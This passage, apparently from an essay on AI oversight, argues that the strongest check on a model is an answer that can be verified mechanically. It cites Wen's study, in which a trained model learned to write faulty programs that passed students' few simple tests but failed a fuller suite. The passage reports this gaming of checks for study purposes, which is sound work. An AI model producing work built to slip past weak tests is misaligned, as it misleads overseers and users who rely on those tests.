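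The strongest check is to ask for an answer that can be verified without relying on a reader's judgment, such as a proof in Lean, a program that has to run, or a forecast with a date. Its value depends on how thorough the verification is. The programming students in Wen's study also ran tests, but in a pilot study they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the trained model learned to produce faulty programs that passed them. The full set of about 34 tests per problem caught the faults.
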